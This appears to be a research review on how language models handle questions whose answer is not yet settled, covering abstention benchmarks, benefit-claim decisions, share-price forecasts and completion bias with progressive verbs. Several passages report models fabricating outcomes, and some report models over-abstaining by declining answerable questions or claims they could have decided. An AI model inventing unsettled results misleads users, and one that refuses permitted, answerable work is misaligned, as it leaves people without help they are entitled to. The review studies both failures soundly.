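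The researchers wrote 320 scenarios and gave each one to six models under three stated rules: the record was incomplete, complete, or complete only for certain kinds of fact. In 192 scenarios, the right answer depended on the rule. Llama 4 Maverick did best on these, getting all three versions right in 99% of them, compared with 77% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 18% for Llama 4 Scout, the lowest score. Several models often answered "unknown" when the correct answer under the rule was "no". In a version where the models had to approve, deny or ask for more information, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked for more information in 22% of the cases it should have denied.

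Likewise, if the assistant has a complete, up-to-date log of board decisions and the log doesn't list a new office, the assistant can report that the board has not chosen one. But if the assistant has only the employee's message, the fact that it doesn't mention a decision is weak evidence that the board hasn't made one.

This also complicates the ClinDet-Bench results. The three basic prompts had no instructions for items missing from the description, so the models may have filled in some values by following the ordinary habit of treating unmentioned items as absent. The worked examples made the rule clear by scoring anything "not mentioned" as either 0 or 1. Some of the large improvement may therefore have come from explaining this convention rather than from teaching the models to consider every outcome.

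### Choosing what to do before the outcome is known

People can often settle what to do even when the outcome itself is open. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, study choices between acting and holding back when some event may or may not happen. Let p be the probability of the event, c_FP the cost of acting when it does not happen (a false positive), and c_FN the cost of holding back when it does (a false negative). The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × c_FP, and the expected cost of holding back is p × c_FN. The two are equal at

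p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Acting is the better choice if p is at or above p*, and holding back is better if p is below it.

In one of their cases, a university adviser has to decide whether to offer academic support to a 27-year-old student who passed none of nine courses in the first two semesters. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000. The adviser should therefore offer support if the chance of dropping out is at least 100 / (100 + 1,000), or about 9.1%.

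Nobody will know for some time whether the student drops out, so an assistant that reported either outcome as fact would be making it up. But it can recommend support today without a precise probability, because the recommendation is the same whether the chance of dropping out is 20% or 90%. This is the same test as before, applied to a range of probabilities instead of scores. The finance team's choice of how much to set aside for rent follows the same formula, with a vote for Bristol as the event.

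Yamin and colleagues then remove the cost of unnecessary support and instead tell the model that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. The student's record and the cost of 1,000 for missing a dropout stay the same. Suppose the model puts the chance of dropping out at 90%. Support is then the better choice only if unnecessary support costs less than 9,000. The right response in this test is to give the probability, point out the missing cost, and recommend neither option.

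That standard is strict. A human adviser might reply that 45 minutes of anybody's time could hardly cost nine times as much as losing a student. If the adviser can safely rule out any cost above 9,000, they can choose without knowing the exact cost. The test still marks that answer wrong because it allows the missing cost to be any amount. In ordinary use, an assistant could state the limit: "Offer support, unless it would cost you more than 9,000."

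### Teaching small models to notice a missing cost

The researchers tested six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, the kind an organisation might run on its own computers. They drew 200 cases from 20 public datasets on subjects such as loans, hospital readmissions and machine failures. When all the costs were present and the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability they had just given.

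In a second task, half of the questions had one or both costs replaced with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The models had to say which cost was missing, if any. When they answered directly, they were right 11% to 43% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning or a worked example helped the larger models, but none scored above 87%.

The researchers then *fine-tuned* the models, which means training them further on examples of the desired answers. Fine-tuning on short answers raised accuracy at spotting missing costs to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93% for the other five. These models were worse at the decision itself: when nothing was missing, 12% to 27% of the actions they chose were wrong given the probability they had stated.

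The researchers therefore combined two fine-tuned models. The first checks whether both costs are present. If one is missing, it gives a probability, names the missing cost and stops. Otherwise it passes the question to the second model, which was trained only on complete cases and makes the choice. This combination was the most accurate option for five of the six models, getting the whole task right 88% to 99% of the time, compared with 78% to 94% for a single fine-tuned model.

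A missing cost is different from a pending result because the user may well be able to supply the cost. The question also asked outright whether there was enough information, which employees rarely do. The results show that small models can learn to check for missing information when asked.

### Benefit claims with facts missing

Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, tested larger models on a task closer to everyday office work. With help from Colorado's labour department, they wrote 250 questions about unemployment benefits. They left one to four facts needed for the answer out of 56% of the questions, so the correct response to those was "inconclusive".

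One claimant, for example, quit within a week of a permanent pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour. Under the official guidance, it matters whether the cut was unreasonable and whether the worker objected to it. The case description gives the usual local pay for the job, which helps with the first point, but does not mention an objection.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT 5.2 and Google's NotebookLM all received the relevant law and the department's guidance. They were right on 84% to 90% of the complete cases but averaged only 15% on the incomplete ones. Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of 139 incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. The prompt asked for a "clear determination", which probably encouraged the models to give one.

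The assistants had the most trouble with nearly complete files. GPT 5.2 correctly held back on 70% of the cases with four missing facts. It did so far less often when only one fact was missing, and Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM did so in only 7% of those cases. This fits the assistants' tendency in the medical pairs to mistake a fuller file for a settled one.

More detailed instructions not to assume unstated facts, and to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing, had mixed effects. GPT 5.2's accuracy rose from 30% to 90% on incomplete cases but fell from 85% to 68% on complete ones, so it was declining many claims that it could have decided. Sonnet 4.5 improved from 8% to 44% on incomplete cases and from 84% to 90% on complete ones, but it still missed most of the incomplete cases.

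The researchers' own method, SPEC, divides the work into steps. The first lists everything the law requires for this kind of claim. The second compares the list with the file and marks each requirement either as satisfied, with a quotation, or as unaddressed. The third applies the determinability test, stated in words, by checking whether any of the gaps could change the outcome. The system decides the claim only if none could. With Sonnet 4.5 used throughout, SPEC was right on 89% of complete cases and 89% of incomplete ones. When a single step did all three jobs, accuracy fell to 83% on complete cases and 75% on incomplete ones.

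A caseworker could get the facts missing from these claims by asking the claimant or the employer, whereas the office employee can only wait. The models were also making a decision themselves rather than reporting someone else's.

SPEC's advantage in practice depends on how many real files are incomplete. Afane and colleagues cite a study in which human adjudicators sought further facts in 87% of claims, and suggest that SPEC's advantage would therefore be even larger in real use. This holds when SPEC is compared with models given the ordinary prompt. If 87% of files were incomplete and accuracy on each kind of file stayed the same, GPT 5.2 with that prompt would be right on about 37% of claims, compared with 89% for SPEC. But with the detailed instructions, GPT 5.2 would reach about 87%, and SPEC's lead would shrink from nine points in the test to two. Most of that remaining lead would come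 from the complete files, where GPT 5.2 fails to give the right answer in almost a third of cases.

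## How often do models answer when no answer exists yet?

To count how often a model holds back, researchers first have to decide which replies count as abstentions. In a multiple-choice test, they can add an option such as "I abstain" and see how often the model picks it. Free-text replies are harder to classify because a model can decline in many ways, so researchers usually have a second language model grade each reply.

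Kirichenko and colleagues graded replies in AbstentionBench with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The grader received the question, the reply and a long set of instructions, and classified the reply as an abstention or not. Under the instructions, a reply counts as an abstention if it answers each possible reading of an ambiguous question, or if it gives an approximate answer with a warning that it may be out of date. The grader would probably classify the conditional answer about the office as an abstention, along with the bare refusal and the vague hedge, but it might or might not classify the labelled estimate as one.

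Three of the researchers also graded 300 replies by hand. They used half of these to improve the grader's instructions and the other half to test it. The grader's marks matched theirs 88% of the time. It found 83% of the real abstentions, and 86% of the replies it marked as abstentions were correctly marked. Errors of this size could hide a difference of a few points between two models. The grader was also given the benchmark's label for whether the model should have abstained, which may have influenced its marks in borderline cases.

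### Why tests need answerable questions too

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 unsettled questions and 100 answerable controls. The model declines 80 of the unsettled questions and 10 of the controls. A common way to combine the two results is Youden's J, which dates from 1950 and originally rated medical tests:

J = share of unsettled questions declined − share of answerable questions declined

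| What the model does | Unsettled questions declined | Answerable questions declined | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines mostly the right ones | 80% | 10% | 0.70 |
| Declines fewer, but never wrongly | 70% | 0% | 0.70 |
| Always declines | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always answers | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Declines at random, half the time | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A model that always answers or always abstains gets no credit under J. The first two models have the same J, but only one of them ever over-abstains, so it helps to see both shares as well. J also doesn't measure whether the model answers the controls correctly.

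Simple accuracy is easier to inflate by always declining to answer. One of Aggarwal's tests contained 216 questions that nobody could answer yet and 72 controls, so a model that declined everything would have been right 75% of the time. Aggarwal had planned to subtract the percentage of wrong responses from the percentage of right ones, with a target score of 42. Always declining would have scored 50, so Aggarwal dropped the measure.

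Even J can mislead if the controls differ too much from the other questions. In the same test, every unanswerable question contained the word "will" and none of the controls did, so a model could have reached a perfect J of 1 by declining every question containing that word. Aggarwal checked for this with the questions about the covered die and the alarm, described earlier.

A recent test on Arctic science shows how much controls matter. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) made two versions of each of 194 multiple-choice questions from research papers. One version included the correct answer, while the other had an additional wrong answer in its place. Both offered the option "I abstain from answering".

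One of the eight models, which the paper calls ChatGPT Astra, abstained on about 74% of the questions without a correct answer, but also on 63% of the questions that included one, so its J was only 0.11. This was still the highest of the eight, and the average was 0.05. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and ChatGPT 5.6 Terra almost always picked an answer in both versions. Only ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed a statistically significant difference between the two versions.

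These scores are low partly because the questions are obscure. If a model has no information about a finding in Arctic ecology, abstaining is reasonable whether or not the correct answer is on the list. The questions are also all settled, since their answers are in published papers.

### Results on AbstentionBench

AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, and Kirichenko and colleagues ran 20 models on it. Their main measure is *recall*, which is how often a model abstained when it should have. They focused on recall because the models rarely declined answerable questions. The table shows the recall of Llama 3.1 8B in each of the six scenarios.

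| Scenario | Example | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Stale information | The current audience score of a television series | 95% |
| Unclear intent | When "we" last missed a basketball tournament, with no team named | 82% |
| Unknown answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics | 79% |
| Subjective question | Who is the most innovative living inventor | 73% |
| Missing context | Which of two students wants to study science, when the text mentions only that they met a counsellor | 69% |
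| False premise | When George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* | 53% |

Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average score across all the datasets, at 71%, followed by GPT-4o at 69%. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 scored 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion.

The datasets that come closest to testing unsettled questions are the "future unknown" part of Known Unknown Questions and Known Unknowns, which also includes questions about future events. Models did well on Known Unknowns, in some cases almost perfectly. When asked about the 2050 Olympics, Qwen 2.5 replied that the host had not been determined and that the International Olympic Committee usually chooses several years in advance.

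However, the office question also resembles the one about the two students, Betty and James, because each text offers two possible answers without settling which is right. OLMo 7B, a small open model, answered that Betty wanted to study science. As evidence, it quoted a sentence that was not in the text, about her plan to major in computer science. Good results on the Olympics question may therefore be a poor guide to results on the office question, where the text already contains a plausible answer.

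### Newer models on similar questions

The models in the original study date from 2024 and early 2025. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists May 2026 results for some newer models in *Abstention on AbstentionBench BB Known Unk*. Recall on Known Unknowns was 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 96% for GPT-5.2 and 83% for Gemini 3. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 23 unanswerable questions, in which case GPT-5.2 failed to abstain on one and Gemini 3 on four.

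The same models appear to do much worse on FreshQA, a dataset of questions about current affairs. Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench FreshQA* gives recall of 73% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36% for GPT-5.2 and 20% for Gemini 3. But models are supposed to abstain on this benchmark if the correct answer changed between late October and mid-December 2024. A model with more recent training data may know the new answer, in which case it should give it. Low recall on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that newer models answer when they shouldn't.

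Access to web search could also change how models handle open questions. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without web search. One of their questions, "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?", presupposes that the tournament is over, much as "Which office did they choose?" presupposes that the board has voted.

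The models abstained on 65.0% of questions about future events and unsolved problems without search and 60.4% with it. Nearly all of this drop came from Hermes3-3B, a small model that fell from 80.5% to 35.6%. Excluding Hermes3-3B, the average would be about 63% in both conditions. Search did raise accuracy on the answerable control questions in this category, from 41% to 60%.

### Reasoning models

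Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were based on. Recall fell from 66% for Llama 3.3 70B to 46% for DeepSeek R1 Distill, and from 71% for Qwen 2.5 32B to 43% for s1.1. The 24% drop that the paper highlights is the average of these two falls in percentage points. It is based on only two comparisons, both involving early reasoning models.

A typical error came from a maths problem that the researchers had cut down to its last sentence, "How many bolts in total does it take?" The model s1.1 reasoned that the question must be about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000.

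Later work found similar results on some tasks. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their ordinary versions and found that the reasoning models' ability to abstain lagged further behind their ability to answer. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on instructions for robots and found that GPT-5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning settings.

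But more reasoning does not always make models less cautious. On science questions with missing context, OpenAI's o1 had a recall of 63% at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. Reasoning also made GPT-5.5 far more accurate on the medical pairs described earlier. That test asked which of two files held enough information, so the model could focus its reasoning on that question. An employee who only asks for a rent figure does not ask the model to check whether it has enough information.

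Kirichenko and colleagues found that instructions could help too. They told the models to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient, and to question incorrect assumptions instead of answering. Recall rose for both ordinary and reasoning models, with little increase in unnecessary abstentions. The researchers doubted that this fixed the models' underlying difficulty with uncertainty.

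### Medical questions without a correct option

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark MedQAbstain for *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*. They removed the correct answer from multiple-choice medical exam questions and added the option "I abstain", which they presented as a safety-critical choice with consequences for patients. Leading models still rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question and showed only the answer options.

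The models picked answers even when the questions were hidden and they had no basis for choosing among the remaining answers, so a list of options may be enough to make a model pick one. The employee's message contains such a list, with two offices and two rents.

*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method with 17 models and found that the wording of the option to decline mattered. Its hardest questions came from real cases in a medical journal. Each question offered three incorrect answers and one way to decline. GPT-5.2 declined in about 50% of cases when the option was "None of the Above", 25% when it was "I don't know" and 20% when it was "I need assistance". Choosing at random would have produced 25%.

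The difference is partly excusable. A model that can identify the diagnosis and detect that it is missing from the options can truthfully pick "None of the Above", whereas "I don't know" would be false. But a wrong diagnosis is also false, and it could do the patient far more harm.

Unlike the office question, both medical tests had a correct diagnosis that was already established, and their exam format implies that one of the options is right. The Arctic results also show that "almost never" does not describe every current model, since some abstained often even when the correct answer was available.

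### Questions that only time can settle

Aggarwal studied questions that nobody could answer yet. In the main experiment, 12 models had to say whether the price of a share would be higher in ten trading days. All 40 cases came from after the models' training data ended, and Aggarwal balanced them so that half of the prices later rose.

Each model acted as an analyst advising a client. It could give the probability of a rise, search the web, or tell the client that the outcome was unpredictable. The instructions stated that a search could not return news from the future. Aggarwal counts giving a probability as a *commitment*.

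| What the model saw | Commitment |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| The question and two prices | 14.8% |
| The question and a full set of market indicators | 54.0% |
| The question and the same indicators for a different asset | 3.5% |

The extra data did not lead to good forecasts. Aggarwal scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a rise and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The models with the full set of indicators scored 0.281, worse than the 0.250 that a constant forecast of 50% would get.

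A second experiment tested whether the data had to be real. The models committed 24.5% of the time with only a few basic figures, 37.6% with a full set of real data, and 36.8% when Aggarwal replaced all the figures with ones from another date. The similarity of the last two rates is unsurprising, because the replacement figures were consistent with each other and the models had no way to notice the change. The more important result is that both full sets made the models commit more often, although neither could settle the question.

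Models also committed to an answer more often when given more indicators. In a further test of seven models on questions about cryptocurrencies, they committed 0% of the time with no indicators, 5% with two, 32% with four and 50% with seven. This resembles the medical pairs, in which adding a relevant fact made an open case look settled.

Aggarwal then asked about cryptocurrency prices, sports matches and rain ten days ahead, this time including answerable control questions. In one control, the models had to say whether an indicator shown in the data was above 42.6. The models didn't decline any of the 864 controls, and they got only one wrong among those with a readable answer. Trouble reading the data therefore can't explain why they committed to answers on the unanswerable questions.

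The models differed widely. The table shows how they handled the unanswerable questions when the models had the most data. It leaves out two models whose replies Aggarwal's software often could not read.

| Model | Gave a probability | Searched | Declined | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.1% | 1.4% | 12.5% | 0.12 |
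| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.8% | 27.8% | 1.4% | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.6% | 29.2% | 19.4% | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.20 | 26.4% | 36.1% | 37.5% | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.6% | 0% | 76.4% | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.4% | 25.0% | 55.6% | 0.56 |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.1% | 0% | 87.5% | 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0.67 |

More capable models were not reliably more cautious. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, never gave a probability here, while Claude Opus 4.8 usually did. Aggarwal compares this with *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should. The best of 17 models scored only 59.5% on it, and general task ability poorly predicted which models would hold back.

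A model's rate can also vary between experiments. In the experiment with invented data, Haiku committed on 45.8% of the questions with real indicators and Opus on 12.5%, although Opus has the higher rate in the table. The three Claude models accounted for most of the rise in that experiment. Of the other models, four never committed and three nearly always did, whatever data they had.

The models often seemed to recognise that an answer could not be known when asked to consider whether it could. Aggarwal added a paragraph of instructions telling them to classify this first. With the full indicators, they called the outcome irreducibly uncertain 90% of the time, and after doing so they almost never committed to an answer. The added paragraph reduced commitment from 54.0% to 10.2%, while a paragraph of the same length asking the models to be thorough and diligent reduced it only to 47.6%.

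### Is a probability a mistake?

The main weakness of these results is that they count a probability as commitment, even though a model can give one without making anything up. If a client asks whether a share will rise, "about 52%" is clearly an estimate, and quite a sensible one. Most of the models' forecasts were close to 50%. Aggarwal reports that if only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50% had counted, the commitment rate with the full indicators would have been 7.5% instead of 54.0%.

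The experiment is better evidence about when models will make a forecast than about how often they report a decision that nobody has made, because making a forecast, even an overconfident one, is different from inventing an outcome.

The weather questions are also flawed because the data included a probability of rain from a forecasting system, and such forecasts have some skill ten days ahead. A model that was given "24%" and answered about 24% may have given the best possible reply, yet Aggarwal counted it as an error. Commitment was highest on these questions, at 55.7%, compared with 34.7% for cryptocurrencies and 36.8% for sports. Aggarwal could not check the forecasts because he had no record of whether it rained, and he acknowledges that weather is the weakest of the four subjects. The sports questions have a similar problem, since the results were also missing and the better team tends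 to win.

Aggarwal worked alone, and choices such as what to count as a commitment greatly affected the headline figure. But Aggarwal published all of the models' raw replies, so anyone can recount them under a different definition. Several repetitions with other events also found little difference between real and invented indicators.

The instructions may have made the models more cautious than usual. They stated that the models could tell the client the outcome was unpredictable, whereas an employee asking for a rent figure doesn't mention that option. The rates in the table therefore can't be applied to ordinary conversations.

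### A small model that learned to decline

Aggarwal also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to hold back. The training set had 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unanswerable cases included impressive-looking but irrelevant figures. Aggarwal paired these with cases in which the figures settled the question, so the model couldn't succeed by declining whenever it saw figures.

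On the 40 share questions, the trained model never committed to an answer, even with the full indicators, though with so few cases its true commitment rate could be as high as about 9%. It answered all the matching controls. When given two prices, however, it asked for a useless web search in 27 of the 40 cases instead of declining.

The training carried over to other subjects, with J ranging from 0.62 to 1.00 on cryptocurrencies, sports and weather over six training runs. The model declined every question like the one about the covered die and answered 96% of those like the one about the alarm, so it had not simply learned to decline questions about the future.

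It failed when prompts asked for only a decision and a probability, and the model wrote just those two lines with no reasoning. In one run, J stayed at 0.83 or above in all three subjects, but in another it fell to 0 in all of them. Accuracy on the same answerable controls dropped from 89–99% to 46–78%. The model usually replaced its refusals with pointless searches, but in some runs it also declined many questions it could have answered.

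The worst result came from a version trained on 516 cases instead of 540. In one of its four runs, the model gave a probability for all 48 cryptocurrency and weather questions. Those probabilities were on average 18.5 percentage points away from 50%. This matters for products that make a model fill in a form, because a model might handle the employee's question well in conversation and still put £42,000 in a box labelled "annual rent".

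### Guessing at facts that other people know

A related habit is guessing at facts that a model does not know. *All evaluations*, a page from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The test penalises wrong answers and rewards a model for abstaining when it is unsure. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0, however often it abstains.

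When Artificial Analysis introduced the test, Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. The others gave at least as many wrong answers as right, although they could have abstained. Claude 4.1 Opus is older than the Claude models in Aggarwal's experiments, so current models may score quite differently.

The test is only indirect evidence about unsettled questions, because somebody knows the answer to every question in it. It requires a model to recognise gaps in its own knowledge, while the office question requires it to notice that the vote is on Thursday and infer that no answer exists yet. A model that rarely guesses at obscure facts might still give the employee a rent, since nothing in the message is obscure, and one that does guess at obscure dates might still see that the board has not voted.

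### Tests that come closer to pending decisions

None of these tests includes a message about a pending decision followed by a question about the result. Tests of memory come closer, because they involve a user's own plans and circumstances. *LongMemEval* (Wu et al., 2024) gives assistants long chat histories and includes some questions about things the user never mentioned. The right reply is that the history doesn't contain the answer. This checks whether an assistant makes up missing facts, such as details of an office move the user never mentioned, but not whether it makes up the outcome when the user has said that the board will vote on the move on Thursday.

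AgentMemGate includes plans whose outcome is open, but it mostly tests what the assistant stores. In ClinDet-Bench, the test of medical scores with missing findings, GPT-5.2 failed to recognize most of the open cases with the plain prompt, although it did very well on Known Unknowns. The difference suggests that high scores on questions about the distant future don't reliably predict how a model will do when the context makes one answer look likely.

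A more direct test could use two versions of the employee's message, one from before the vote and one that adds the result. The model should hold back on the first and give the rent on the second. A third version, also from before the vote, could ask whether the rent will fit a budget of £50,000, which would identify models that decline whenever a vote is pending. Researchers would also need to grade the wording of the replies, since "probably £42,000" and "£42,000" are very different answers to an employee about to send a note to the whole staff.

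## Do models take an unfinished event for a finished one?

People often describe a pending decision as under way. An employee might write that the board "is choosing an office" or that the firm "is negotiating the rent". Neither sentence reports a result, but a careless reader could easily infer one. Linguists have studied such inferences for decades, and several research groups have recently tested language models on them.

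### Verbs with and without an endpoint

If a boy was running in the park, he ran in the park, even if he stopped after a minute. But if a carpenter was building a gazebo, the carpenter didn't necessarily build one, because the money may have run out halfway. Both sentences use the *progressive*, the form with "was" and "-ing", so the difference must come from the verbs.

The philosopher Zeno Vendler sorted verbs by how the events they describe unfold in time. Running is an *activity*. It has no built-in endpoint, and any part of a run is also running. Building a gazebo is an *accomplishment*, which takes time and is complete only when there is a gazebo. An *achievement*, such as reaching a summit, happens in an instant, so "she was reaching the summit" describes the last steps of the climb and leaves open whether she got there. *Human Temporal Inferences Go Beyond Aspectual Class* (Pruś,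 Steedman and Lopez, 2024) lists "choose between two options" as an achievement, so "the board was choosing between two offices" doesn't imply that it chose one.

"The carpenter was building a gazebo" seems to describe part of the building of a gazebo, even though the gazebo may never be finished. Linguists call this puzzle the *imperfective paradox*. In 1977 the linguist David Dowty proposed an answer based on possible worlds, meaning different ways that events could go. On his account, the sentence is true if the carpenter finishes the gazebo in every *inertia world*, a world where things carry on from that moment without interruption. The actual world need not be one of these, since a storm or an unpaid bill can interrupt the work, so the sentence can be true whether or not the carpenter finished.

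### ImperfectiveNLI

*The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (Ma and Miyao, 2026) tests whether models make this distinction. Its dataset, ImperfectiveNLI, uses 100 verbs with an endpoint and 100 without. Each verb appears once with an interruption and once without, which makes 400 items in four groups.

| Group | Text | Statement to judge | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint, no interruption | The carpenter was building a gazebo. | The carpenter built a gazebo. | Unknown |
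| Endpoint, interruption | The carpenter was building a gazebo, but a storm destroyed the frame. | The carpenter built a gazebo. | False |
| No endpoint, no interruption | The athletes were running on the track. | The athletes ran on the track. | True |
| No endpoint, interruption | The same sentence, with "but it started to hail" added | The athletes ran on the track. | True |

The researchers gave these items to seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The basic prompt told each model to act as a strict logician, rely only on the text and avoid common-sense assumptions. The table shows how often the models answered "True" in three of the groups, which is correct only in the last column.

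| Model | Endpoint, no interruption | Endpoint, interruption | No endpoint, no interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 98% | 51% | 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 46% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 55% | 97% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 98% | 57% | 100% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 100% | 47% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94% | 50% | 100% |
| GLM-4 9B | 97% | 75% | 100% |

Six of the seven models almost always inferred that the carpenter had finished. This is *completion bias*, the tendency to infer that an action under way reached its goal. Ma and Miyao call it "teleological bias" and suspect that it comes from training text in which people who set out to do something usually succeed. The near-perfect scores for running are not evidence of understanding, because a model that turned every "was doing" into "did" would score just as well.

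The errors on interrupted work are more worrying, since the text itself mentions the storm that interrupted it. All seven models still inferred that the work was finished in roughly half of these cases or more. The interruption made no real difference for Qwen2.5.

The models' accuracy on these items was even lower, from 3% to 47%, but these figures make the models look worse than they were. Gemma 2 had the lowest accuracy, yet it inferred completion in only half of the cases and mostly answered "Unknown" in the rest. That answer is defensible because it doesn't add a made-up outcome and the event could still be completed later, as when a carpenter rebuilds after a storm.

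The carpenter may well have finished the gazebo, but a reader can't tell from the text. By contrast, the present tense in "The board is choosing an office" implies that the board has not chosen yet, which gives a model a stronger clue than anything in the uninterrupted items. However, the test made holding back easier by offering "Unknown" as an answer.

### Prompts that made the models more careful

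Ma and Miyao tried three other prompts. In one, they explained the linguistic rule and gave examples of both kinds of verb. In another, they asked the model to reason step by step about whether the action had an endpoint and had reached it. In the last, they asked the model to first list three situations in which the action took place but the result did not follow. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1 on the items without interruptions.

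| Prompt | Correct on unfinished events | Correct on activities | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2% | 98% | 0 |
| Linguistic rule | 36% | 99% | 0.54 |
| Step by step | 67% | 65% | 0.32 |
| Three situations | 97% | 0% | 0 |

The gap is the share of activities for which the model correctly answered "True" minus the share of unfinished events for which it wrongly answered "True". As with Youden's J, a model that always infers completion and one that never does both score 0.

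By this measure, the last prompt did not help. Llama-3.1 stopped inferring that the carpenter had built the gazebo, but it also stopped inferring that the athletes who were running had run. Ma and Miyao call this a "calibration crisis". The prompt was partly responsible, because it required three situations in which the athletes were running but did not run, which is impossible.

The linguistic rule worked better for Llama-3.1, which improved on unfinished events without getting worse on activities. It still answered "False" for 19% of the unfinished events, although the text supports "False" no better than "True". The rule raised Qwen2.5's accuracy on unfinished events from 47% to 89%, but lowered its accuracy on activities from 97% to 72%. It had no effect on DeepSeek, which still inferred every time that the event was finished.

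With step-by-step reasoning, models sometimes treated ordinary activities as if they might not have happened. One reply described the athletes' running as "ongoing or at least not explicitly completed" and so did not conclude that they ran. This is a form of over-abstention. If an employee writes that the directors were discussing both offices on Monday and asks whether they discussed Bristol, the answer is yes, even though the vote is still to come.

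### Model size and types of verb

The researchers also ran five sizes of Qwen2.5 with the basic prompt.

| Parameters | Completion inferred, no interruption | Correct on interrupted work | Correct on activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 100% | 21% | 100% |
| 7 billion | 53% | 20% | 97% |
| 14 billion | 61% | 24% | 98% |
| 32 billion | 9% | 53% | 92% |
| 72 billion | 16% | 43% | 97% |

The two largest models did far better than the rest, with little loss on activities, but the improvement with size was not quite as steady as Ma and Miyao describe. The 14-billion-parameter model inferred completion more often than the 7-billion one, and the 72-billion model did so more often than the 32-billion one. No frontier model was tested. The trend suggests that one would do better than the seven small models, though it comes from a single model family.

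Accuracy also seemed to depend on the type of goal. The seven small models averaged 46% on interrupted events for verbs of motion towards a goal, such as "cross", compared with 21% for changes of state, such as "repair", and 18% for verbs of creation, such as "build". Ma and Miyao suggest that models are especially unlikely to drop the inference that a new object exists.

The evidence for this is thin. There were only eight motion verbs, so a single verb could change a model's score by 12.5 points. Models did about as badly on creation verbs as on change-of-state verbs, and when the text mentioned no interruption, they did slightly better on creation verbs (9% against 7%). None of the 100 verbs with an endpoint was "choose", "decide" or "vote".

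### What human readers infer

The correct answers in ImperfectiveNLI come from linguistic theory. Three native speakers rated the sentences for grammar, fluency and clarity but did not answer the questions. Ma and Miyao acknowledge that ordinary readers might disagree with the theory.

Earlier work found that they often do. In 2024 Pruś and colleagues asked 108 native English speakers questions such as whether "I was eating a strawberry" necessarily means that "I ate a strawberry" is true. Participants answered by moving a slider between "No" and "Yes".

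Participants gave a clear "No" for only four of the 30 phrases with an endpoint: writing a novel, finding a parking spot, reaching the summit and returning home. They leaned towards "Yes" on fourteen and were split on the other twelve. People tend to finish a strawberry once they start it, but many novels are never finished. One participant described "weighing up the probability" that the person would complete the action.

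That is sensible in conversation, and it partly justifies the models' answers. But their prompt had explicitly ruled out common-sense assumptions, and it doesn't explain why they inferred that the event was finished after a storm had destroyed the frame.

Pruś, Steedman and Lopez (2025), in *World Knowledge Resolves Some Aspectual Ambiguity*, repeated the survey with interruptions added, such as a bird stealing the strawberry. Answers shifted towards "No" for about half of the accomplishments and for seven of the eight achievements.

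People still disagreed about some phrases. One sentence described somebody who lost interest in a book and never finished the last chapter. Many participants accepted that this person "read a book", perhaps because one can read a book for an afternoon without reaching the end. Everyone knew the person hadn't finished the book, so this kind of disagreement is about what the words mean.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 the questions 300 times for each phrase. The table shows how often it answered "Yes" to some of them.

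| Phrase | No interruption | Interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Eat a strawberry | 94% | 0% |
| Peel an orange | 50% | 0% |
| Build a house | 0% | 0% |
| Choose between two options | 0% | 0% |
| Read a book | 0% | 85% |

Across all 20 accomplishments, GPT-4 answered "Yes" about 38% of the time without an interruption and 5% with one. Nearly all of the 5% came from "read a book", where GPT-4 answered "Yes" more often when told that the reader had given up. These rates are much lower than those of the seven small models on ImperfectiveNLI, although the phrases and instructions were different. GPT-4 almost never answered "Yes" for returning home or reaching the summit, whereas GPT-3.5, in the 2024 study, had still overwhelmingly done so.

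GPT-4 could also be too cautious. People readily infer that someone who "was studying history" had studied history, but GPT-4 accepted this inference only 25% of the time.

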